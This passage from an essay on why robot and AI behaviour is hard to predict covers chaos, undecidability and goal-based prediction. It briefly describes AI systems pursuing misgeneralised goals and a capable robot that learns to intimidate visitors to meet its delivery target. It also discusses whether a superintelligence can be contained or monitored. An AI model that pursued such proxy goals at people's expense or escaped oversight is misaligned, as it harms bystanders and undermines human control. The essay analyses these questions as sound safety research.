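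Rañó then tested the idea on a wheeled robot in a fenced square with 5.3-metre sides. The stimulus was the area of free floor that a laser scanner detected on each side of the robot. With one square block near the centre, the robot drove 27 laps around it, always in the same direction. With two objects at the middle of opposite sides, its path varied more but showed no clear sign of chaos. He then shortened the scanner's range so the robot could no longer detect distant obstacles. It drove straight across open floor and turned only near an object, and its path showed no clear pattern in more than 30 minutes.

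The proof about the equations is stronger evidence than the experiment, because Rañó judged the real robot's path by its appearance and by the comparison with the ball, and did not report a Lyapunov exponent for it. But the result separates chaos from weak emergence, which Bedau does not attribute to typical Braitenberg vehicles. It is easy to explain why this vehicle turns and speeds up, but the explanation does not help predict where it will be in ten minutes.

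### When feedback shrinks errors

Most useful robots keep correcting themselves, which limits how far their errors can grow. Suppose the delivery robot follows a line down the corridor. Every second its steering removes half of its sideways error, while bumps and slipping wheels add at most 1 cm of new error. If it starts on the line, it is at most 1 cm off after one second, 1.5 cm after two and 1.75 cm after three, and the error never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cm. A forecast that the robot will stay within 2 cm of the line is as reliable for the next hour as for the next minute. Without steering, the same bumps and slips could push it 60 cm off the line within a minute.

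In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) derives the general rule for one kind of error in world models, programs that learn to predict how a robot's surroundings will change. If λ is positive, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as in the table above. If λ is zero, new errors add up in proportion to time. If λ is negative, the total error settles at a fixed level, which is above zero because new errors keep occurring.

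Feedback can shrink errors only in the quantities it controls. The delivery robot corrects its course towards the ward, but it may have no reason to pass a parked trolley on one side rather than the other. Its arrival can then be easy to predict even if its path is not.

Young and Pugeault found this pattern in simulated robots whose controllers had learned by trial and error to maximise a reward. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three training methods produced controllers with negative exponents, so small errors died out. These tasks reward the robot for keeping everything in one place. In harder tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, all three methods produced chaos. In one example, changing the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees made its run significantly different from the original after 50 steps. When the controller did nothing, the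 largest exponent was zero in every task. The chaos therefore came from the controllers' feedback, which means that feedback can create chaos as well as remove it.

The usual reward for walking covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso, so training doesn't reward the controller for correcting small differences in how the legs move. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) retrained existing controllers to stay close to one successful run in every dimension that the robot could observe. For a simulated humanoid trained to walk with a method called SAC, the exponent λ fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, while the humanoid's score rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Since the horizon is proportional to 1/λ, it became about 56 times as long, which no realistic improvement in the initial measurement could achieve.

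Across the six tasks, retraining cut the SAC controllers' exponents by factors of 8 to 56. It cut the exponents of controllers trained with another method, PPO, by a factor of about three at most, and in one task the exponent rose slightly. All the exponents remained positive, so the robots were still chaotic.

Robot arms can also reach the same result by different paths. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, tested three models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated arm. They changed conditions such as the lighting or the camera angle and examined only the runs in which the arm still completed its task. In one of these runs, the arm dropped a bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate as instructed. Models with similar success rates could differ substantially in how much their movements changed. These runs do not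 show that the arms are chaotic, because moving a camera is a much larger disturbance than the tiny ones that define chaos, but they do show that a high success rate is weak evidence about the path an arm will take.

### Chaos or noise?

Estimating an exponent from a recording is harder than calculating it from equations. The usual method is to find two moments when the robot was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly its later paths separated. The paths will also separate if a wheel slips or the camera data gives the wrong position for the robot. A positive exponent from a real robot may therefore be due to noise instead of chaos, or to both.

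Nehmzow and Walker's own results give some reason for this suspicion. A wall-following robot corrects errors in its distance from the wall, and if it starts 1 cm further along the wall, it should stay 1 cm ahead. So they expected an exponent very close to zero under ideal conditions, such as in a simulation. The real robot's exponent was 0.1, so at least part of the divergence probably came from imperfect sensors, wheels or tracking. Nehmzow and Walker also describe the billiard-ball robot as moving "randomly". If its program used random numbers to choose its turns, two runs from identical starts would have separated even without chaos. The exponents may still be a fair guide to how quickly forecasts of this robot fail, but they are weak evidence about why the forecasts fail.

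Researchers can test a robot's movements for chaos. *Deterministic chaos in mobile robots* (2015) recorded robots' positions during repetitive tasks and found that earlier positions helped to predict later ones, as they should in a deterministic system. The recordings also gave different results from surrogate data, which are artificial versions of a recording with its nonlinear structure disrupted. If the results had been the same, there would have been no sign of chaos. The robots with chaotic dynamics adapted better to both familiar and new environments.

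The simulated walkers provide clearer evidence of chaos because the simulator is deterministic, and for SAC the controller was too. Slipping wheels and faulty cameras cannot explain why those runs separated, so learned controllers can be chaotic. For each physical robot, researchers have to measure how much of the divergence comes from chaos and how much from noise.

### Why chaos alone is not a limit in principle

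Chaotic systems are deterministic by definition, so Laplace's demon could predict them exactly. Even a predictor with imperfect data can reach any horizon by measuring the starting state precisely enough. Chaos makes such precise measurement extremely difficult, but on its own it makes a system unpredictable only in practice.

To forecast the billiard-ball robot for much longer than 74 seconds, we would have to know its position to within less than the width of an atom. Still longer forecasts may require more precision than physics allows, in which case chaos would amplify random physical noise into visible differences. The noise would then make the forecast impossible in principle, and chaos would only determine how soon the noise matters.

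Gat's argument therefore depends on its second step. Chaos explains why a small unmodelled bump can ruin a forecast, but it does not rule out a predictor whose model includes the bump. The essay's conclusion is more convincing as a claim about what engineers can predict, because they will never measure every bump in a hospital floor.

Even for engineers, the conclusion holds only for detailed, long-range forecasts. A chaotic system can have a stable long-run distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state. Rañó points out that a chaotic path eventually passes close to every point it can reach, so a chaotic robot could be useful for exploring or patrolling an area. Its operator could rely on it to cover the area without knowing where it will be at a particular time.

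Gat later took this statistical approach. In his 1995 paper, he still concluded that researchers had no adequate basis for predicting how robots behave in unengineered environments, but he also reported repeatable experiments in which a simulation accurately predicted the statistics of a real robot's behaviour. The times and distances the robot needed followed an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve. If the delivery robot's times followed such a distribution with an average of 10 minutes, about 37% of deliveries would take longer than 10 minutes and about 5% longer than 30. The hospital could plan for these delays even if nobody could predict which deliveries would be late.

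## Limits of computation and self-prediction

Chaos is a problem for predictors who know a robot's starting state only approximately. The theory of computation limits even a predictor who knows the exact state and has a copy of the controller and a perfect model of the building. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain yes-or-no questions about programs, and a controller is a program.

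### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops, while one that looks for the last digit of pi never will. It is often hard to tell whether a program will stop. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, imagines a program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. Nobody knew at the time whether it would stop, but Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, so we now know it won't.

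The halting problem is to find one method that works for every program. Given any program and any input, the method must always finish and must correctly tell us whether the program will ever stop on that input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) outlines his argument, which goes roughly like this:

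1. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite.
4. H is therefore wrong about D, so it does not solve the halting problem after all.

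Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no method can solve every case of it, though many individual cases may still be easy. To find out whether a program ever stops, we can run it and wait, and if it stops, we have the answer. But if it is still running after a year, we still don't know whether it will ever stop.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends this result to nearly everything that programs do. For example, no general method can tell, for every program, whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. The same is true of any other property that concerns what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

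### Will the robot ever enter the room?

Suppose a hospital wants to keep robots out of an operating theatre, and an inspector offers a method, RoomCheck, that correctly determines from any robot's controller whether the robot will ever enter the theatre. To make the inspector's task easier, we can assume that the corridors are empty, the battery never runs out and the robot gets more memory whenever it needs it.

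We can now take any program T and any input I, and write this controller:

1. Stand still and run T on I.
2. When T stops, drive into the operating theatre.

The robot enters the theatre if T stops, and stands in the corridor forever if T does not. We could therefore use RoomCheck's answer about the robot to determine whether T stops. Since we can write such a controller for every program and input, RoomCheck would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

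Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this construction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They consider a control strategy that blocks the AI whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise, which requires a method for deciding whether a given program will do harm. They replace "enter the theatre" with a procedure that harms people, and the same argument shows that no such method can exist. Because they assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, they conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

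The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A more cautious checker could approve the controllers it can prove safe and reject the rest. It would never approve a dangerous controller, though it would sometimes reject a harmless one.

### A ball that computes

Questions about the motion of a simple object can also be undecidable. Moore's paper describes a particle whose bounces between mirrors carry out the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The digits of the particle's position represent the symbols on the tape. Curved mirrors stretch or shrink distances, which shifts the digits left or right as the machine moves along its tape. Predicting whether the particle will ever reach the region that represents the machine's "halt" state therefore means predicting whether the machine will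 ever halt.

This obstacle differs from chaos. In a simple chaotic system, a forecast *t* steps ahead requires about *t* digits of the starting position, and those digits are enough to determine the answer. In Moore's system, no general method can answer the question even when the starting position is known exactly. Long-run averages, which help with chaotic robots, do not help here, because no general method can calculate the Lyapunov exponents of such systems or even decide whether a system is chaotic.

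Moore's particle moves in three dimensions. Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can also simulate any Turing machine, although some of the walls need infinitely many small wiggles.

This undecidability does not carry over to the robot that Nehmzow and Walker drove around an arena like a billiard ball. The robot's position could store an endless tape only if every digit of it mattered, and tiny bumps on a real floor change all but the first few digits. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) proved that a little random noise makes the long-run statistics of systems that stay within a limited region computable, at almost every noise level. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result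 to any amount of noise. Noise therefore makes the robot's next few bounces harder to predict, but it also makes its long-run statistics computable.

A robot's digital memory is a more plausible source of undecidability, because it can store a bit reliably despite small disturbances. But as Braverman and colleagues note, a computer needs unlimited storage to act as a full Turing machine, and every robot's storage is finite.

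### One robot, one shift

These theorems may barely apply to real robots. They concern every possible program, with unlimited memory and time, whereas a hospital has one robot with a fixed amount of memory that works shifts of limited length.

CSER, an existential-risk research centre in Cambridge, makes the first part of this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely work out what a particular program will do, though they could not do so for every program. If a controller only drives the robot between the pharmacy and one ward, it is easy to show that the robot will never enter the operating theatre.

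Engineers can also make a robot easy to check, for example by adding a simple guard between the controller and the wheels that cuts the power whenever the next movement would cross the theatre's threshold. To find out whether the robot will stay out, an inspector then only has to examine the guard, the position sensor and the brakes. The controller can run any program, including T, without affecting the answer.

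Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that existing methods for proving programs correct work only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence would be useless under such restrictions. CSER replies that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. This is a good reply to the claim of impossibility, but checking such an AI could still be hard, because nobody has defined harm as exactly as an engineer can specify a doorway.

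The time limit makes it decidable whether the robot will enter the theatre, whatever its controller is, because the predictor can simulate every decision the robot makes within the limit. At ten decisions a second, the robot makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift and about 3.2 billion in ten years of continuous work. If it spends the whole shift running T, it stays where it is.

The limit on memory also removes the undecidability, but prediction can then require much more computation. If *n* bits are enough to describe everything that affects the robot, including its position and surroundings, there are 2ⁿ possible states. If the system is also deterministic and nothing enters from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself forever. If the robot has not entered the theatre by then, it never will.

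Going through every state is easy for a thermostat that has only two. But 300 bits of memory, which hold fewer than 40 characters of plain text, allow 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to go through them all, and a real controller has billions of bits. The system may start repeating itself much sooner, but this isn't guaranteed. The finite-memory reply therefore makes the task possible in principle, though it may still be physically out of reach. Under the finite-mission reply, an ordinary computer can finish the task.

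However, simulating a shift shows what the robot will do in only one set of surroundings, and a safety inspector wants to know what it will do in all of them. Even if each scan had only two possible results, "clear" or "blocked", ten scans a second for half a minute would allow 2³⁰⁰ sequences of readings. Nobody can simulate them all, so the inspector needs an argument that covers many cases at once, such as a proof that the guard always works.

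Some physicists doubt that undecidability applies to real objects, since every experiment is finite. Quanta Magazine reports Moore's reply that it is almost "solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists do rely on infinite idealisations, such as modelling the ocean as a continuous fluid, and this is a good reason to study undecidability in physics. But the idealisation leaves out the limits that make it possible to answer whether a robot will enter a room before its shift ends.

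### No shortcuts

A question may be decidable and still take a lot of work to answer, as with predicting what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible processes. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that the only way to find the state of such a process a million steps ahead is to work through the million steps.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) proves a related limit for "deciders", which are machines or people that answer yes or no within a time limit, with silence counting as no. Suppose a general method could forecast every decider's answer in no more steps than the decider takes. One could then build a decider that runs the method on itself and gives the opposite answer. The method would be wrong about this decider, just as H was wrong about D. Any general method must therefore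 sometimes take more steps than the decider does.

The proof shows only that no method can take a shortcut around the decision-making process for every decider. Lloyd also concludes that nobody can take such a shortcut at all, but his own example is a counterexample. At lunch in a favourite restaurant, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order chile rellenos. His wife knew in advance what he would order, without simulating his brain.

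A faster copy of an irreducible robot can predict what the robot will do, even though there is no shortcut, because the copy completes the same steps sooner. The same method works for weakly emergent behaviour. Lloyd also accepts that a faster simulation can predict behaviour, and imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain and announces the person's decision before they have made it.

As with the R pentomino, it is hard to prove that a process has no shortcut, even if it is extremely long. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only six internal states that stops after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. No computer could run that many steps, so whoever discovered that the machine stops must have found a faster way to calculate what it does.

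### Predicting at a coarser scale

People usually need less detail from a forecast than a full simulation provides. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether leaving out detail makes complex systems easier to predict. They used the 256 simplest cellular automata, each a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

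Their method divides the row into blocks and replaces each block with a single coarse cell. They then look for a new rule that correctly predicts the coarse cells. Running the original rule and then coarsening the result must give the same row as coarsening the starting row and then running the new rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a coarse cell the value 1 only if all three original cells were 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous step. A solid stretch of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end each step, so we can work out without simulating anything that a stretch 21 coarse cells wide will be 11 wide after five steps and gone after eleven.

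Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. They do not know whether the other 16 have none or whether their computers were too slow to find one. A coarse version is not always easier to predict than the original. Rule 105, for example, turns into rule 150, which is about as complex.

The evidence is also weaker for systems known to be irreducible. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110, which can carry out any computation, had been proved irreducible; rule 146 had not. One coarse version of rule 110 is perfectly predictable, but only because it records where the pattern 01010 occurs, which rule 110 never produces after the start. So irreducibility does not rule out coarse predictions, but the predictable features may not be the ones we care about.

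In many physical systems, we can predict overall properties without being able to predict the details. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can still predict the air pressure. Robots also have useful regularities at a coarser scale, such as the share of litter that a garbage-collecting robot picks up.

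### The contrary robot

A forecast can also fail because the robot finds out about it. Suppose that a screen at the junction displays a forecast of the delivery robot's next turn, and that the robot runs this program:

```
forecast = read_screen()
turn("right" if forecast == "left" else "left")
```

If the screen shows "left", the robot turns right, and if it shows "right", the robot turns left. Both possible forecasts are wrong. Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the problem as an equation. Let *P* be the forecast and *A* the robot's action. The forecast is correct if *P* = *A*, but the robot makes sure that *A* = not-*P*. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy

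*P* = not-*P*

which has no solution. More data or a faster computer would not help, because the forecaster already knows exactly what the robot will do in response to each forecast.

Displaying probabilities would not help either. The robot could turn right whenever the screen shows at least a 50% chance of a left turn, and turn left otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

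The contrary robot is still completely deterministic, and anyone who has read its program can predict it if the robot can't see the forecast. If the screen shows "left", an engineer can write "right" in a notebook and be correct every time. The limit therefore applies only to forecasts that the robot can read. The halting problem differs in this respect, although D also does the opposite of what H predicts. The robot also works without unlimited memory, using a screen and two lines of code.

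Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a computer cannot fully predict its own future, partly because it cannot foresee whether it will be able to answer certain questions about its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could refuse to consider these questions and return an error message, which it could easily predict. In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. In his view, a prediction is only true if it would remain true after the person heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because an event can be determined even if it depends on whether someone announces the prediction. For example, the engineer's forecast is correct as long as it stays in the notebook, even though the robot would have done something else after reading it.

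In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven described a harder case for forecasters. His contrary agent works out the forecast from the same information the forecaster used, then does the opposite. Keeping the forecast secret does not prevent this. But the robot has to reproduce the forecaster's calculation before it acts, so the strategy fails against a forecaster with a faster computer or private data.

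Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an external predictor, such as a demon outside the universe, from an embedded one, whose forecasts are themselves physical events. An external predictor could foresee everything in a deterministic universe, including a forecast shown to a robot on a screen and the robot's response to it. An embedded predictor always has some influence on what it predicts, and may be unable to find a forecast that remains true once made. Rummens and Cuypers admit that this influence is often negligible, as when astronomers predict Jupiter's orbit. A forecast that an engineer writes in a notebook likewise hardly affects a robot.

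A forecast can be correct even if it affects the robot. Suppose the screen shows how many minutes the delivery will take, and a longer displayed wait leads more people to use the corridor in the meantime. If a displayed time of *P* minutes makes the delivery take 6 + *P*/2 minutes, then a forecast of 12 minutes will come true, since 6 + 12/2 = 12. The forecaster only has to account for the forecast's effect. The contrary robot is different because its program makes every such forecast false.

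### Can a robot predict itself?

A robot programmed to forecast its next turn and then do the opposite would always forecast wrongly. It could not avoid this by hiding the forecast from itself, because it needs the forecast to choose its turn. More generally, Lloyd argues that a robot would take longer to forecast a decision by simulating its whole decision-making process than to make the decision, so it would usually do better just to decide. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free, since we too cannot know what we will decide until we have gone through the process of deciding.

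But robots can predict themselves in simpler ways. The delivery robot could choose a corridor two seconds before turning, switch on an indicator light and then stick to its choice. It could predict its turn because it would already have chosen the corridor.

Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an agent that reasons by computation and forecasts with limited precision cannot, in general, determine its own prediction horizon. To do so, the agent would have to establish, for every length of time, whether its forecasts remain accurate from every starting state. Ganguly bases this argument on the halting problem and on Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of reasoning rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

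Ganguly only sketches a proof, and the sketch has a gap. The paper relates finding the horizon to the halting problem, but it does not show how a method for finding horizons would reveal whether an arbitrary program stops. The operating theatre example did show this for RoomCheck. The two problems also differ in an important way. The halting problem is hard because a program might run forever without giving any sign that it will never stop. But Ganguly assumes that the agent's errors grow exponentially, so its forecasts must fail at some point. An agent that could check them against more and more precise simulations would eventually detect the failure. An agent that cannot run such simulations is limited by a lack of precision rather than by undecidability.

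Some version of the claim is probably true anyway. Moore showed that no general method can even decide whether a system is chaotic, so it would be surprising if one could find the prediction horizon in every environment. But the delivery robot only needs the horizon for one hospital, which it can estimate by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. Suppose 950 of its last 1,000 five-second forecasts of its position were within 50 cm, but only 400 of its last 1,000 ten-second forecasts were. It would then have good reason to trust its forecasts for about five seconds in those corridors. Ganguly also sees the argument as a reason to rely on statistical or external checks instead of an agent's proofs about itself.

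## Predicting an agent from its goals and past behaviour

A nurse can often predict which way the delivery robot will turn at the junction without knowing how its controller works. The nurse knows that the robot is carrying medicine to the ward and sees two beds blocking the left corridor, so a right turn is the obvious guess. People predict each other in the same way. This method may fail if the robot is better at its task than the person predicting it, or if it enters conditions in which nobody has watched it.

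### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, calls this method the intentional stance. He compares it with two other ways to predict a chess-playing computer:

- **Physical stance:** The predictor works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a whole game this would take absurdly long, but it is the only way to predict a breakdown, for example that the computer won't respond because it is unplugged.
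- **Design stance:** The predictor follows the instructions in the program and assumes that the machine works as designed.
- **Intentional stance:** The predictor also assumes that the design is good, and asks which move would be most rational given the machine's goals and information.

Dennett claims that treating a chess computer as if it had beliefs and desires gives useful forecasts, not that it really has them. He thought the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out which move was most rational. A second computer running the same program could still predict the moves, though people working by hand could not.

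Forecasts from the intentional stance are precarious, as Dennett says. The nurse may see a bed that is outside the scanner's range and wrongly assume that the robot has detected it. Two routes may be equally good, or a flaw in the controller may make the robot choose a worse route. The predictor may also be worse than the machine at finding the best move, and several writers have argued that this makes smarter agents unpredictable.

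### Yampolskiy's proof

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a wiki article on reasoning about smarter agents, quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to know exactly what the character would do.

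The article applies the same idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance just by thinking about the position.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction:

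1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all the decisions. A beginner can predict a world-class chess program's move when it has only one legal move, and can usually predict that it will recapture in a queen trade. This is consistent with Yampolskiy's formal claim, which is only that people cannot predict the specific actions "precisely and consistently".

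The second step also assumes that the predictions come in time. Someone working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper would eventually find its move, but this would take far longer than a lifetime. This person could predict Deep Blue correctly and still lose every game played with a clock. If the operators paused Deep Blue for long enough, the prediction would come before the move.

The third step fails if the predictor has help. Suppose a child's phone runs an exact copy of a deterministic chess program faster than the original runs. The child can announce each of the program's moves in advance, and could beat grandmasters by playing them, without having become a strong player. If we count the phone as part of the predictor, the predictor is as capable as the program, which is not a contradiction because the definition compares the superintelligence only with people. If we don't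 count the phone, the proof covers only people who predict without such tools. Either way, the proof does not rule out every possible predictor.

Someone can also predict a decision without being able to reason as well as the agent, as Lloyd's wife did when she foresaw his lunch order. Similarly, if a chess program plays its first ten moves from a stored list, anyone who has read the list can predict them.

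An unaided person who plays worse than a chess program still can't predict all its moves in time. This matters to anyone who supervises a very capable robot, but it makes the robot unpredictable only in practice. Arbital adds that even this limit may not apply in a very simple, closed domain. In noughts and crosses, for example, people know how to play perfectly, so no machine can surprise them with a better strategy.

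An agent can also surprise us without being smarter than us. Yampolskiy quotes the point that an AI may be less capable than people overall but search among options that people find hard to consider. The imaginary garbage-collecting robot was not especially intelligent, but its engineer still could not explain its strange paths.

### Predicting the outcome without the actions

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that we can often foresee what an intelligent system will achieve even if we cannot foresee the steps, and that statistical forecasts of its actions can be better than random guesses.

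*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but you can confidently predict that it will reach the airport. You can make this prediction without knowing where the journey starts, as long as you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

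Yudkowsky also imagines a weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player believes Kasparov is better and so expects him to win, but would guess the same move for both of them in any given position.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue, which chooses its moves at random with exactly the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue plays each with that probability. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, your chances get worse because it has probably found something better than you saw, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder that improves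 your chances.

So probabilities for an agent's individual actions may leave out much of what we know about it. Arbital attributes this to our limited computing power, since we cannot work out the rest of the game after each possible move.

The method works even if the agent has little intelligence. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay compares the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and the number of people present. The thermostat keeps correcting the temperature, just as the delivery robot keeps steering to correct its distance from the line on the floor.

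Predictions based on an agent's goals fail if the agent cannot overcome the obstacles to those goals. A thermostat cannot keep a room at 20°C if the heater is too weak for a cold night. If two equally good chess programs play each other, we cannot predict the winner just from knowing that both have the goal of winning.

Some forecasts don't depend on the agent's goal. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some of what a very advanced AI could do. If the delivery robot's motors cannot drive it faster than one metre per second, it will be within 60 metres of its present position a minute from now, however clever its controller is.

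### How precisely must we know the goal?

The airport forecast was easy because the friend had offered to drive there. The goal of a trained controller is harder to establish. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it has only learned to prefer red ground. Both goals produce the same behaviour in the labyrinth, but when someone gives the robot red paint, it starts painting the floor.

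They conclude that we cannot avoid the problem of prediction by appealing to an agent's goals. If "goal" is only a summary of what the agent tends to do, we have to predict its behaviour before we can state its goal. If the agent learned its goal in training, we may be wrong about what it learned. They grant that knowing a goal that engineers had built in directly would solve the problem, but they do not expect highly capable systems to have such a goal.

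Another online essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, argues that as agents become more capable, they become harder to predict and we need to predict them more precisely. Its first argument is a variant of Yampolskiy's proof. An intelligent agent needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and anyone predicting its actions has to capture that model. A less intelligent predictor has a worse model, so it cannot predict a sufficiently intelligent agent exactly.

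A predictor needs an accurate model of the agent, but it doesn't need to know as much about the world as the agent does. A driver who knows far fewer roads than a satellite navigation system can still predict that it will choose the motorway for a 300-kilometre journey. The essay argues that it is implausible for a less intelligent predictor to make up for its worse model by being faster or simpler, because more intelligent agents will usually have been under more pressure to become efficient, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. This is a reason to doubt unaided human predictors, but it doesn't apply to a copy of the agent's controller running on a faster computer.

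The second argument is that a small error in our description of an agent's goal can do more harm when the agent has more ways to pursue that goal. Suppose the delivery robot's training rewards it for arriving on time but not for being considerate. A simple controller can only choose the emptier corridor, but a more capable one might discover that visitors jump aside if it drives straight at them. We can correctly forecast that both robots will deliver the medicine on time, but to predict how the second will treat visitors, we also need to know how much weight its goal gives them.

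This argument is stronger, but how precisely we need to know the agent's goal also depends on what the agent can do. A separate device that slows the robot down near people would limit the harm, even if nobody learned anything more about its goal. Such limits are much harder to set for an agent that can write software or persuade people, because nobody can list everything it might try.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple method could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system's behaviour will stay within acceptable limits. If such a method existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they think is impossible. But the method would only have to show that the result will be acceptable, and a robot could know that it will choose a route outside the operating theatre without yet knowing which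 route. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outside observer might predict a deliberating agent, and that their argument does not rule out predictions with high probability.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Even if we know exactly what an agent is trying to achieve, its actions also depend on what it expects each action to lead to, and its past behaviour may not reveal those expectations. For example, a hospital porter has seen for a year that a delivery robot avoids the lifts at mealtimes. The robot's controller may predict delays from the crowds its scanner detects, or from the time of day. If the lifts are crowded at every mealtime and at no other time, both explanations fit everything the porter has seen. But if the hospital moves lunch from noon to one o'clock, the porter should expect the robot to use the lifts at noon under the first explanation and to avoid them under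 the second.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict in such cases. The agent is an AI that uses an internal model of causes and effects to calculate which decision has the highest expected value of an outcome *Y*, a number between 0 and 1, and chooses that decision. The model only has to represent how the AI chooses, and need not be a separate part of its program.

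The observer cannot see the internal model but has several advantages. The observer knows what *Y* is, and has complete statistics on what follows each decision in the environment where the AI was trained. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model is correct about the effects of its decisions in that environment:

*P̂*(*V* | do *d*) = *P*(*V* | do *d*) for every decision *d*

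*V* stands for all the measured variables. *P* gives their true probabilities, and *P̂* gives their probabilities according to the internal model. "Do *d*" means the AI makes decision *d*.

Now the environment changes. For two decisions *d* and *d*′, the preference gap is the difference between their expected outcomes in the new environment, according to the internal model:

Δ = *Ê*(*Y* | do *d*) − *Ê*(*Y* | do *d*′)

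If Δ is positive, the AI prefers *d*. The observer has to consider every internal model that fits the statistics, which leads to two definitions:

- **Weak predictability:** The observer can rule out at least one decision, because it is not the best one in any model that fits.
- **Strong predictability:** The observer can rule out all decisions but one, because the same decision is best in every model that fits.

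Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decisions that the observer rules out include the dangerous ones.

### Theorem 1

The first theorem in the paper covers changes that fix a variable *Z* at a particular value *z*, while everything else works as before. The AI makes its decision in a context *c*, which is the information it has at the time. For each decision, the observer needs three numbers from the training environment:

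- *p* is the share of cases in which *Z* had the value *z*.
- *q* is the share of cases in which *Z* had the value *z* and the context was *c*.
- *m* is the average outcome in the cases that *q* counts.

After the change, the decision's expected outcome in context *c* can be anywhere between these limits, depending on the internal model:

lowest = *mq* / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

highest = (*mq* + 1 − *p*) / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

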